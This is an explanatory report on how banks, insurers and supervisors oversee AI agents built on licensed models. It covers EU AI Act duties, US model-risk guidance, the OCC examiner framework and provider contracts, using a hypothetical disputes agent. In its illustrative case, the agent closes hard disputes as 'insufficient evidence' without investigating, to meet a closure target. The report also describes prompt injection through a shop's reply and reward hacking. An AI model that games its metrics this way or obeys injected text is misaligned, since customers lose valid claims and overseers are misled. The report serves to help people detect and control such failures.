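# Oversight of AI agents that banks, insurers, hospitals and engineering firms build on licensed models

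## How companies build agents on licensed models, and who checks them

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model that other companies can license and adapt to many tasks. Training one takes more expertise, time and computing power than most firms outside the AI industry have. Banks, insurers, hospitals and engineering firms therefore license a model from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and build on it.

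Banks, insurers, hospitals and engineering firms increasingly build agents on licensed models. An agent is software in which a model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools, such as looking up an account or issuing a refund, while a plain chatbot only replies in text. The model provider is the company that trains the model and licenses it to others. The deploying firm is the bank or other company that builds and runs the agent. An in-house agent system is the agent together with the firm's instructions, data, tools, permissions and checks. The provider publishes tests of its model but usually knows little about what a particular bank has built with it, and the bank generally doesn't share its own test results.

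People in the field disagree about what counts as an agent. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its June 2026 consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, defines agentic AI as systems that perform complex, extended tasks autonomously, often with limited human oversight. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) has a more specific definition, in which a language model must determine the actions, their order and their number during the task. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, mentions a "simple rules-based agent", which would not count as an agent under that definition. Two banks with identical software could therefore give opposite answers to a survey about adoption. Partly for this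 reason, Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise readers to be somewhat skeptical of banks' adoption claims.

### A disputed-payments agent, part by part

A hypothetical bank uses an agent to handle 10,000 disputed payments a day. A customer might report that a shop charged her twice, or that a sofa never arrived. The agent reads the claim, checks the transaction, the receipt and the shop's reply, then refunds the money, rejects the claim, asks for more evidence or passes the case to a member of staff.

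Only the provider that built the licensed model can change the original, though some providers let customers train a copy further on their own examples. The bank picks a version and a few settings. It can run as many test cases as it is willing to pay for, but it cannot inspect the training data or, with most commercial models, the internals. The provider may also replace the version the bank tested. The FSB suggests that firms ask, before they buy, how much human oversight the provider exercises over updates. That seems wise, because after an update the bank is using a different system from the one it tested.

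The bank's disputes team and engineers write the instructions, a few pages of ordinary prose on what counts as evidence, when to refund and how fast to work. They can rewrite these pages in an afternoon and change thousands of decisions the next day. Staff can try out new wording on a test copy of the system, but the provider's testers never had the bank's wording. Unlike a program running code, a model may also fail to follow its instructions. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an instruction makes a forbidden action less likely but does not block it.

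The system also retrieves documents for each case. The bank's engineers built the search software, but customers and shops wrote much of what it finds, so anyone who can file or answer a dispute can change part of what the model reads. A dishonest shop might add a line to its reply telling the agent to close the case in the shop's favour. This is called prompt injection. The bank can test for it by planting such lines itself, but it cannot anticipate everything a fraudster will write. It is unclear how far banking's older rules on model testing cover these documents. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members discussed in February how those rules apply to prompts and retrieval layers as well as to models.

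The agent acts through separate tools for looking up transactions, writing to customers, issuing refunds and closing cases. The bank's engineers connect the tools and its security staff set the permissions. Permissions are a firmer control than instructions, because an agent without the refund tool cannot issue a refund whatever its instructions. But they are also blunt. Permissions to read customer records and to send email are each routine, but an agent with both can leak data, and most access controls are not based on what the agent did one step earlier. The FSB recommends giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. For payments, it recommends human approval above a certain value or a person between the agent and the payment system. Bank staff can test permissions much as they test other software.

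Our invented agent may also deal with other agents, such as a fraud-scoring agent that the bank bought from a vendor and an agent that the shop runs. The bank can change the vendor's agent only if the vendor agrees, and it can't change the shop's agent. It can test its own agent against the vendor's and against an imitation of the shop's. Kaptein and colleagues describe how agents can cause a breach together even if neither breaks a rule. In their example, an advisory agent reads confidential data about a deal and gives a task to a trading agent on the other side of an information barrier. The trading agent's reply contains related information, which the advisory agent now holds alongside the restricted data. A checker would need both agents' records to notice the breach.

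The bank's engineers decide what goes into those records, the logs, which determines what every later checker can find. The FSB proposes that firms record the agent's reasoning at each decision point, the data and tools it used, and the outcome, including the agent's interpretation of success. An auditor can test the logs by tracing a sample of cases through them and comparing the entries with the payment records.

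Finally, a person approves some of the actions before they take effect. The bank chooses which ones, perhaps every refund above £1,000, and can change that threshold. It can test its reviewers by adding cases with known errors. The FSB's final guidance, published in October 2026, called for clear, risk-based triggers for human approval, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). A trigger based on refund size will never send a wrongly rejected claim to a reviewer, because a rejected claim has no refund.

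### Two ways to get the same case wrong

Suppose the customer disputes a £600 charge for the sofa that never arrived, and the agent rejects her claim. It may have mistaken the order date on the receipt for the delivery date. That would be an ordinary failure, which is an error of fact, reasoning, data or software not caused by an unwanted aim.

In the other version, the bank's instructions set a target of closing 95% of cases within a day. The shop has not replied, and chasing it would take a week. The agent closes the case for "insufficient evidence" without investigating, does the same with other hard cases, and meets its target. This is misaligned behaviour, in which an agent competently pursues something its principals (the people it acts for) did not want, or pursues its task by means they would forbid.

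The customer gets the same letter whether the agent misread a receipt or closed the case without investigating, but the bank needs a different check for each error. Someone who compares a random sample of decisions with the receipts will find the misreadings. Uninvestigated cases are harder to find because they improve the number that managers watch. To find them, a checker has to pick out the hard cases and look at what the agent did before closing them, including whether it wrote to the shop.

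The term applies to the second version because the bank wanted its disputes investigated and would have forbidden the shortcut had anyone asked. It doesn't imply malice or hidden wishes. The target was arguably badly chosen, and the managers who set it share the blame. A clerk under the same pressure might have done the same. The records don't always make it easy to tell such a case from an ordinary fault. If the tool for writing to shops had broken without anyone noticing, the logs might contain the same run of uninvestigated cases.

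Financial regulators have begun to treat the pursuit of goals as a separate risk. In its June draft, the FSB suggested that firms adapt their personnel controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". By October it had dropped that advice and warned instead that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways", according to The Express Tribune. In *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, an opinion article for bankers, Galletti (2026) argues that an unexpected action taken to pursue an assigned goal can create weaknesses that are hard to spot at the time and can compound while the agent keeps working.

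### Why tests of the model do not settle the matter

The provider will have tested its model before release, perhaps very thoroughly, but those tests cannot have included this bank's 95% target, its tool for closing cases, or its practice of sending only large refunds to staff. All three contributed to disputes going uninvestigated. With a different target, the same model might have followed up with every shop.

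Kaptein and colleagues make a more general argument. They describe an agent's work on a task as a path, a sequence of steps in which earlier results affect later steps. The same agent may take different paths on the same task, and many violations come from the combination of steps rather than any single one, as with the permitted database query followed by the permitted email. They conclude that nobody can verify an agent's behaviour before launch, because it has no single behaviour to verify, and that firms need a separate layer of software to judge each proposed step in light of the earlier ones. They report no experiments to support this argument, and two of the three authors are affiliated with a company, Kyvvu.

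The point about sequences seems right, but the point about verification is easy to take too far. A bank can run the finished system on thousands of old disputes, several times each, and estimate how often it goes wrong, as it would for any process that varies. The estimate will not cover disputes unlike the old ones, and it goes out of date when somebody changes the model, the instructions or a tool. The FSB describes a cautious version of such testing, in which staff run an agent repeatedly on every task it may perform and try to force it into forbidden actions, while keeping it away from customers and financial accounts. A disputes agent could be kept away from both only in a trial.

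Tests of the model are still useful. If the provider reports that its model takes shortcuts when given hard targets, the bank knows what to look for. But the harm a system can do does not depend only on how capable or well behaved its model is. The OCC notes that a simple agent with authority to start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority also takes a broad view of what needs testing. According to *BoE moves to test AI risks*, a trade-press report by QA Financial, the authority's definition of an AI system includes the setting in which a firm uses the model, its governance and human checks, and the controls on inputs and outputs.

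### Checks inside the firm

Banks start with an advantage because they have used statistical models for decades to grant credit and measure risk. They developed model risk management, the practice of listing, testing, approving and monitoring models whose errors could cause loss. It relies heavily on validation, which is testing by people who did not build the model or system. The validator of a credit-scoring model can rerun the calculation and compare predicted defaults with actual ones. The disputes agent has no formula to rerun, and often nobody knows the right answer until someone reinvestigates the case.

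The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables Feb 2026* (2026) reports that several participants doubted traditional validation could last as agents spread. They thought its emphasis on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs was no longer tenable for the more complex models. In April 2026, American regulators replaced their older guidance on model risk with the OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026), which excludes generative and agentic models as "novel and rapidly evolving". An American Banker opinion article, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, singles out that passage. In November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for those systems, which it calls Super Intelligence (SI), a name taken from an executive order of September 2026. The OCC applies the name to the technologies previously called artificial intelligence, whether or not they outperform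 people, and also to their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities".

Financial firms commonly divide checking into three lines of defence. The first is the business unit, here the disputes department and its engineers, who own the agent and answer for its results. The second is risk and compliance staff, usually including the validators. The third is internal audit, which examines whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board. The FSB likewise wants staff who took no part in designing a system to monitor it after launch. However, independent reviewers are likely to know less about an agent's weaknesses than the engineers who wrote its instructions. Expertise is also scarce, and bottlenecks in AI skills came up at the Bank of England's roundtables as one possible reason for firms' caution. In a bank with few specialists, the only people able to test the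 agent properly may be the ones who built it.

The firm must also decide how people will oversee the agent while it runs. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can step in. Official definitions of the second term differ. Under the OCC's definition, as summarized by the law firm Morrison Foerster in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a human on the loop monitors actively and has both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. The FSB's definition requires only that a person intervene periodically or where necessary, for instance when the software raises an alert. A disputes supervisor who waits for alerts would meet the FSB's definition but might well fail to meet the OCC's. In the sofa case, she would probably have received no alert, because closing cases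 on time does not trigger one.

Having people approve every case is hardly practical at 10,000 cases a day, and members of the Bank of England's consortium expected human-in-the-loop oversight to come under strain as agents spread. Kaptein and colleagues warn that even when people approve only a selection, a reviewer faced with a long record and little time may become a rubber stamp. The FSB suggests that firms check for reviewers who consistently approve whatever the agent recommends.

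### Who could evaluate the system, and what they could see

Several parties outside the three lines might also examine the disputes agent. Some could provide assurance, an independent assessment that gives others reason to rely on a system. Internal audit can also provide assurance, at least to the board.

| Evaluator | What they can see | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Builders | Instructions, tools, logs and live results | They want the agent to succeed, and cannot see how the provider trained the model |
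| Risk and compliance staff | Test results, samples of cases, the system itself if they ask for access | They often rely on the builders to explain it |
| Internal audit | Almost any record in the bank | Auditors come at intervals and tend to examine controls more than behaviour |
| Model provider | The model, its training and its own tests; some usage data if the contract allows | It cannot tell whether the bank decided a dispute correctly |
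| Outside tester | Whatever the bank opens up, for as long as the engagement lasts | The bank sets the scope and pays the bill |
| Supervisor | Documents and staff on demand, and the practice of many banks | Examiners have little time for any one system |
| Insurer | The bank's answers on its application, and its claims | Most of the detail comes after a loss |
| Court | Evidence that the parties disclose | It sees the cases that somebody brings, usually long after the event |

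No one in the table has all the information. The provider could best say whether a tendency to cut corners comes from training, but it does not know which disputes deserved a refund. The bank can find that out but has no access to the training. The table leaves out the customer with the missing sofa, who sees only one letter and could not tell from it which of the two failures had cost her £600.

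### Confidential scrutiny and absent scrutiny

Almost none of this work reaches the public, so the lack of a published evaluation is weak evidence that no evaluation took place. Suppose the bank's validators found the uninvestigated cases in March, the disputes team removed the target in April, and an examiner reviewed the repair in June. Outsiders would have learned nothing of it, and could not have distinguished this bank from one where nobody had looked. The lack of a published evaluation is equally poor evidence that a thorough one took place, and a bank that answers every question with "our supervisor reviews this" has not told anyone what the supervisor found.

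Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement* reports that the OCC has released, for the first time, its internal policy on "Matters Requiring Attention", the notices in which examiners tell a bank what it must fix. Anyone can now read how an examiner should write up a weakness in an agent that handles disputes, but whether a particular bank has received such a notice remains confidential.

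Firms can also share information about problems with each other without making it public. The FSB encourages financial firms to use secure industry groups to share incidents, in which a system caused harm or broke a rule, and near misses, in which it would have done so had nobody caught it. A second bank could learn about the first bank's 95% target through such a group and check its own, but customers and researchers would still not be told.

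## What laws and supply contracts require

The European Union's AI Act places most of its duties on providers and deployers. According to the definitions reproduced by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority.

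When a bank buys a finished product, the AI company is the provider under the EU AI Act and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds an agent for its own staff is both the provider and the deployer of that agent, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, as the Austrian regulator RTR notes. The company that trained the model is then the provider of the model only.

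Most of the Act's demanding duties apply only to high-risk uses, and the disputes agent probably isn't one. Annex III, which lists those uses, includes judging whether a person is creditworthy and pricing life or health insurance, but not deciding disputes over undelivered goods. The Act therefore leaves testing the agent largely to the bank.

### A credit-scoring agent built in-house

Suppose the same bank builds a second agent that reads a loan application, fetches the applicant's bank statements and produces a score that decides whether she gets the loan. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page lists credit scoring that prevents people from getting a loan as a high-risk use.

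In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. According to the law firm William Fry, a credit-scoring model is high-risk under the draft whether the lender runs it directly or a third party supplies it, but a system used only for pricing is not. Having a loan officer approve each score does not change the classification, according to an article on Mondaq, because human involvement does not change the system's purpose.

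DLA Piper (2026) notes that a bank's money-laundering checks are often out of scope because they don't usually assess creditworthiness. Software that calculates the risk-weighted exposure of a loan portfolio is typically out of scope too, unless the bank also uses it to score the borrowers. That condition matters more for agents than for older software, because an engineer can give an agent a second task by adding a sentence to its instructions, and the bank may not think to reclassify it.

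The provider, here the bank, first decides whether its system is high-risk, under the supervision of national authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

As provider, the bank will have to put the agent through a conformity assessment before using it, sign a declaration of conformity, affix the CE marking, register the system and correct faults. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the list. The bank will assess its credit agent itself. Among the uses on Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies, according to a recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July.

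As deployer, the bank will have a second set of duties, which the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out in full. It must:

- use the system according to its instructions for use, and monitor it on the basis of those instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it;
- make sure that input data under its control is relevant and sufficiently representative;
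- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell applicants that they are subject to a high-risk system;
- suspend the system and inform the authorities if it has reason to think that normal use presents a serious risk.

The first of these is somewhat circular when a firm builds for itself, because the bank writes the instructions as provider and then follows them as deployer. Suppose the managers want decisions within an hour, and the agent starts rejecting applicants with a missing payslip instead of asking for it. Monitoring will catch this only if the bank's own instructions require staff to check what the agent did before each rejection. Article 26 contains no test for such conduct, although a bank could hardly argue that it falls outside the Act, since the amending regulation names "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the high-risk requirements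 address.

Financial firms also get special treatment. A bank that complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial law is deemed to have met the monitoring duty, and it keeps the logs as part of its ordinary financial records. Bank supervisors therefore decide how much monitoring is enough for banks.

### What the supplier owes the bank

Article 25 covers companies that take over a provider's duties for a system someone else made. The European Commission's *Article 25* page lists three ways this can happen. A company may put its own name on a high-risk system already on the market. A hospital group that put its logo on a vendor's high-risk product would be doing this, although the two companies can agree by contract to divide the obligations differently. A company may also substantially modify such a system. Finally, it may change the purpose of a system that was not high-risk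 so that it becomes high-risk, as a bank would if it licensed a general office assistant and used it to score loans.

The original seller then stops being the provider of that system but must help the new provider. The July amendments defined this help as technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation. That would improve on the position described in the previous section, where the bank could see little of what the provider knew. However, the seller owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, and every seller might plausibly add such a line.

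Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a seller cannot keep its system out of the high-risk class by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples and marketing promote those uses. That passage is about classification, and it is less clear whether the same reasoning limits the seller's right to refuse help. In May the Commission was still preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

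A bank that builds its agent directly on a licensed model relies on a different and arguably better paragraph. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the company supplying its model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance needed for full compliance. Suppliers that object to high-risk uses can't opt out, and the exception for free and open-source components doesn't cover general-purpose models. The July regulation also made breaches of either paragraph punishable by a fine.

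How useful this is depends on what counts as "necessary". A bank could reasonably ask how often the model takes shortcuts under time pressure, and the supplier could reply that the bank's own tests would answer that better. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary contract terms, which would help smaller banks with little bargaining power.

According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the Act itself does not address who is responsible for a model after someone else fine-tunes it, as a bank might do with its old loan files. Under the working threshold, whoever modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A bank fine-tuning on a few hundred thousand loan files would use a tiny fraction of that, so it would not become the provider of a new model, but it would still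 be responsible for the agent.

Supervision is divided in a similar way. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models and has exclusive competence over most systems that a model's maker, or another company in the same group, builds on that model. National authorities supervise an agent built by a bank unrelated to the model's maker. As a result, the AI Office, which is the EU body best placed to know about a model's weaknesses, will not normally examine the agent that the bank builds on it.

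### Which duties apply now

Articles 25 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the July regulation postponed them along with the rest of the high-risk rules.

| Duty under the EU AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Supporting AI literacy among staff | 2 February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 |
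| Telling customers that they are dealing with a chatbot | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses on Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products under Annex I | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |

Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reported that banks were pleased with the delay to the act's rules for high-risk systems. The chatbot duty still went ahead in August. The literacy duty now requires firms only to take measures that support their staff's understanding of AI. Because firms need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level, the duty is a weak basis for insisting that a loan officer know how an agent fails.

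Lawmakers agreed to the delay mainly because the technical standards were late. Firms that follow an official "harmonised" standard are presumed to comply with the matching legal requirement, so without standards a bank has to guess what will satisfy the authorities. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, last updated that month. The rest were still in development.

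A private firm's system that is in service before the deadline will fall under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that launches its credit agent in November 2027 could therefore run it for years outside those rules, as long as it makes no significant design changes.

Avoiding a significant change in design may be harder for an agent than for a traditional scorecard. An agent's engineers rewrite instructions, connect new tools and move to new versions of the model, sometimes because the supplier has withdrawn the old one. There seems to be a strong case that a new model inside the same agent is a significant change, since the model makes the decisions. A bank that would face a lot of extra paperwork as a result will probably argue that it isn't. The rule is part of a safety law, but it unfortunately gives firms a reason to put off improvements.

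### American laws on frontier developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Any large bank has that much revenue, but a bank that only licenses a model is not a large frontier developer, because another company trained the model.

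New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 also apply to large developers of frontier models. None of the three laws covers a bank or hospital that licenses a model and builds an agent on it, no matter how many people the agent affects.

Such a firm might still benefit from what developers have to publish. But SB 53 focuses mainly on catastrophic risks, which involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A lending agent that wrongly turned down 3,000 applicants would fall far short of that threshold, so a developer could fully comply with the law without having tested for the fault.

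### Terms of supply

Much of what a model provider and a bank exchange therefore depends on their contract. Large customers negotiate their own terms and seldom publish them, but the providers' standard terms are public and show where negotiations start.

Some of those terms are stricter than the law. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as credit, insurance and medicine without human review. Anthropic's policy at that time required a qualified professional to review such decisions in consumer-facing uses before they became final. These clauses required human review for credit agents two years before the EU's oversight duty takes effect. It is debatable whether they cover a £600 payment dispute.

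A provider can enforce such a clause only if it finds out about a breach. In 2025 OpenAI by default kept business customers' inputs to its programming interface and the model's replies for up to 30 days to look for abuse. For a bank's agent, these records include the bank's instructions, the documents retrieved for each case and the model's requests to use tools. In the sofa case, the records would have contained the 95% target, and a careful reader could have noticed that the agent never asked to write to the shop.

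A provider is unlikely to examine a badly handled dispute, though, because its monitoring targets fraud, hacking, weapons and similar misuse, which such a dispute doesn't resemble. The provider also cannot see whether a person reviewed the decision after the model replied.

Many banks prefer that the provider keep no data. Under zero data retention, which OpenAI offered to approved customers, the provider does not store the content of requests and replies after processing them. Banks have good reasons to ask for this, including their duty to keep customers' affairs private. Automatic filters can still act on a request as it passes through, but nobody at the provider can review a month of disputes together, and the sofa case looks suspicious only when compared with hundreds like it. The bank's own logs become the only full record, so if its engineers recorded too little, the provider cannot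 supply what is missing.

Customers can generally test their own agents, but they may need permission to attack the underlying model. Anthropic's 2025 policy prohibited deliberately bypassing the model's safeguards to obtain harmful output, including by prompt injection, without prior authorization. A bank is probably allowed to plant a message from a dishonest shop in a test file, since it is testing its own controls, but its security team would still be wise to get written permission.

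Auditing the provider is harder. Providers commonly offer outside auditors' reports on their security controls, which help a bank assess the risk of leaks but are of little use for checking whether a model takes shortcuts. EU financial firms have more leverage because the Digital Operational Resilience Act, an EU law on technology risk in finance, requires contracts that support critical or important functions to include rights of access, inspection and audit. Even with those rights, an inspector would need help from the provider's researchers, and probably some experiments, to learn why a model behaves as it does.

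Notice of model changes is usually better defined. Anthropic's stated practice in 2025 was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and OpenAI let customers choose dated versions that stayed fixed until it withdrew them. A bank whose agent uses the "latest" version may get a new model on a day it did not choose. Sixty days is tight for a bank that has to rerun thousands of old cases, fix what broke and get approval from its risk staff.

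### System cards and the AI Agent Index

A provider's most detailed public evidence is usually the system card, a test report it publishes with a new model. Cards typically cover the model's abilities, its resistance to misuse, its potential to help with weapons or hacking, and, increasingly, misaligned behaviour in staged tasks. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, for example, reported on "reward hacking", in which a model satisfies the test without doing the job, such as by writing code that works only for the cases being checked. Those findings are especially relevant to a bank that plans to give its agent a 95% target.

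The bank can't learn from the card, or from any test of the model alone, how often its own agent will do something similar. Most of the tests involve coding, research or invented workplaces, so a low rate in them may not hold for loan files. The provider also decides which results to publish.

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them documentation of the model's capabilities and limitations. Unlike the help due under Article 25, this documentation is something the bank can request now, whether or not its agent is high-risk. It covers only the model, not the agent the bank builds on it.

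Less information is published about finished agents. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Staufer and colleagues released in early 2026, documented 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with their developers. It found no published results from internal safety testing for 25 of them, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Developers may have run tests that they did not disclose.

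The index covers products available to outside users, so it excludes in-house systems. It includes business platforms on which a firm might build an agent, and a bank using one could learn something about its supplier. The index would not include the bank's finished agent, which has its own instructions, permissions and targets.

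## How bank and insurance supervisors inspect these systems

Laws and contracts leave most of the testing of the disputes agent to the bank that built it, and a supervisor can check whether the bank did it. In the United States, federal law requires a full on-site examination of every insured bank at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. Examiners can ask for almost any document, interview staff and look up individual cases.

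An examination usually starts with a list of documents the bank must produce. Examiners read them, question the people responsible, and may test a sample of transactions. If they find a serious weakness, they tell the bank to fix it and later check that it has. Their chance of finding the uninvestigated disputes depends largely on the sample. If they picked 50 large refunds, they would see a staff member's approval on every one, but if they picked 50 rejected claims and asked for the agent's logs, they might notice within an afternoon that the agent had not written to the shops. Published guidance matters partly because it influences which sample an examiner thinks to request.

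### The 2011 guidance on model risk

For 15 years the main American text on this subject was the guidance on model risk management that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011. Bankers know it by the Fed's number, SR 11-7. It defined a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. It defined model risk as the harm that could follow from relying on a faulty model or using a sound one for the wrong purpose.

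The central idea was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective people who know enough to find a model's limits and can get it changed. A validator is not objective if their bonus depends on the launch, and will get little changed if the business unit can ignore them.

The agencies divided validation into three parts:

- an evaluation of conceptual soundness, covering the model's design, assumptions and data;
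- ongoing monitoring, including comparisons with other models;
- outcomes analysis, which compares the model's estimates with what actually happened.

Conceptual soundness is the hardest part to apply to the disputes agent, and ongoing monitoring is easier. Outcomes analysis would be expensive because it means reinvestigating closed cases, but it is the part most likely to have exposed the rejected sofa claim.

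Banks were also supposed to keep an inventory of their models, review each one at least once a year, and write documentation that a newcomer could follow. The same principles applied to vendors' models. A bank that could not see inside a vendor's product had to rely more on the vendor's test results and its own monitoring.

It is debatable whether the disputes agent was ever a model in this sense, because it produces refunds and letters, which are not obviously quantitative estimates. A bank could have argued that SR 11-7 did not apply, though a cautious one could have validated the agent anyway.

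### The April 2026 replacement

In April 2026 the Fed, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance with SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change to national banks, also withdrew the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring and the model-risk booklet in its examiners' handbook. The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

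The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, as well as deterministic software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. It therefore covers neither a sophisticated disputes agent built on generative AI nor a very simple one that only follows fixed rules.

The agencies added that failure to follow the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Rules from 2021 already barred examiners from criticizing a bank merely for departing from guidance, though they could, and still can, criticize an unsafe practice. But SR 11-7 gave validators and examiners a common standard. A validator who wanted to delay a launch could cite it to her managers, and SR 26-2 gives her no equivalent for agents.

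The OCC (2026) presented the revision as part of its efforts to reduce unnecessary burden. Comptroller Jonathan Gould, who heads the agency, later told lawmakers that it had revised the guidance to avoid impeding banks' use of AI, according to Orrick (2026). There is a reasonable case for the exclusion, because methods designed for credit scores fit agents badly. A bank that followed them strictly might spend months documenting a model it cannot inspect without anyone reading the rejected claims. Still, the agencies removed the old text more than six months before the OCC offered anything in its place.

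The agencies also promised to issue "in the near future" a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. Such a request lets them gather evidence before deciding whether to write rules. In mid-June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) still described the request as a plan.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On November 4, 2026, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54), its framework for examining generative and agentic systems. The OCC groups sixteen components into six pillars, with a few components appearing under two. The questions in the table's last column are illustrations and do not come from the OCC.

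| Pillar | Components | A question about the disputes agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | May it reject a claim, or only recommend rejection? |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | What happens to customers if it rejects valid claims for a month? |
| Control | People in or on the loop; management of model risk; governance of data; privacy; legal compliance; cybersecurity | Can text in a shop's reply change what it does? |
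| Oversight | Governance and accountability; people in or on the loop; monitoring of performance; reporting and transparency | Which manager answers for the 95% target? |
| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | Could staff take over the disputes if the agent had to stop? |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | Can an auditor tell from the logs whether it wrote to the shop? |

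Under the first component, as Morrison Foerster summarize it, a bank may document what an agent is designed to do and not to do, which data and systems it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. The bank would do this before launch and again after a material change. In the sofa case, if the bank had written down that the agent must not reject a claim before contacting the shop, an examiner could have checked the logs against that rule. But somebody would have had to anticipate the shortcut to write the rule, and people often fail to do so.

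The performance monitoring component covers both average results and rare events that could cause serious harm. Including rare events is sensible because the disputes agent's average results looked excellent.

The OCC's framework is optional for banks. The OCC does not even expect them to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Almost every suggestion in the framework uses "may" or "could", including the overarching principle that a bank's controls "could" become more intense as the potential consequences grow. A bank would still be unwise to ignore the framework, because examiners may consult it when they meet with the bank.

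The OCC also told examiners not to treat SI as a separate category of risk, but to classify an agent's mistakes as operational, compliance or credit risk, depending on what goes wrong. This makes sense for a single agent, since a customer with a wrongly rejected claim has the same problem whether a clerk or an agent rejected it. It works less well if a bank runs twelve agents on one licensed model and the model tends to cut corners. Each department might record a small problem, and the OCC does not require anyone to add them up. The OCC's component on internal reporting mentions concentrations, so an examiner could still raise the matter.

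A footnote discloses that the OCC prepared the framework with the assistance of SI, and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content.

### Which tier the disputes agent belongs in

The framework includes an example of how to sort systems into risk tiers. A bank may classify a system by its potential consequences, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency", which is roughly how much of a decision the bank hands over to software. Other factors include whether an action can be reversed, how sensitive the data are and how much the agent has permission to do.

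Suppose the bank is American and the sofa cost $600. If the agent only summarized each dispute and a member of staff decided it, the bank would have transferred little agency and could reasonably choose a low tier. If the agent recommended a decision and a person clicked to approve it, the tier should depend on whether that person read the file. The agent described earlier issues most refunds and rejects claims on its own, which suggests a high tier.

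Each dispute is small, but the agent handles 10,000 a day. If it wrongly rejected 1% of them at $600 each, customers would lose $60,000 a day, or about $22 million a year. The bank can reverse a rejection if the customer complains, but a customer who receives a confidently worded letter about insufficient evidence may well give up, and the bank will not reverse a rejection that it does not know was wrong.

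Human oversight could make the tier misleadingly low. Staff review large refunds, so the bank can truthfully tell an examiner that it has a human in the loop, even though nobody reviews the rejections. Classifying each action separately seems more useful than giving the whole agent one label, because a bank would then probably put small refunds in a low tier and rejections in a high one.

The OCC bases none of this on technical sophistication, since even a simple agent with access to payments can do harm. But sophistication matters for misaligned behaviour. An agent built on a capable model might discover that "insufficient evidence" is a quick way to close difficult cases, which a rules-based agent would not discover for itself.

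### What examiners have been asking

In June 2026, Reuters described some of the questions that the OCC and the Fed ask banks about AI (*Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, The Daily Record). Three unnamed sources said that examiners had begun asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening. Examiners also asked whether a system could reach or infer data beyond its authorized limits, whether the bank had a "kill switch", who had the authority to intervene, and how the bank checks its vendors and their subcontractors. One source said that AI now comes up in every bank examination.

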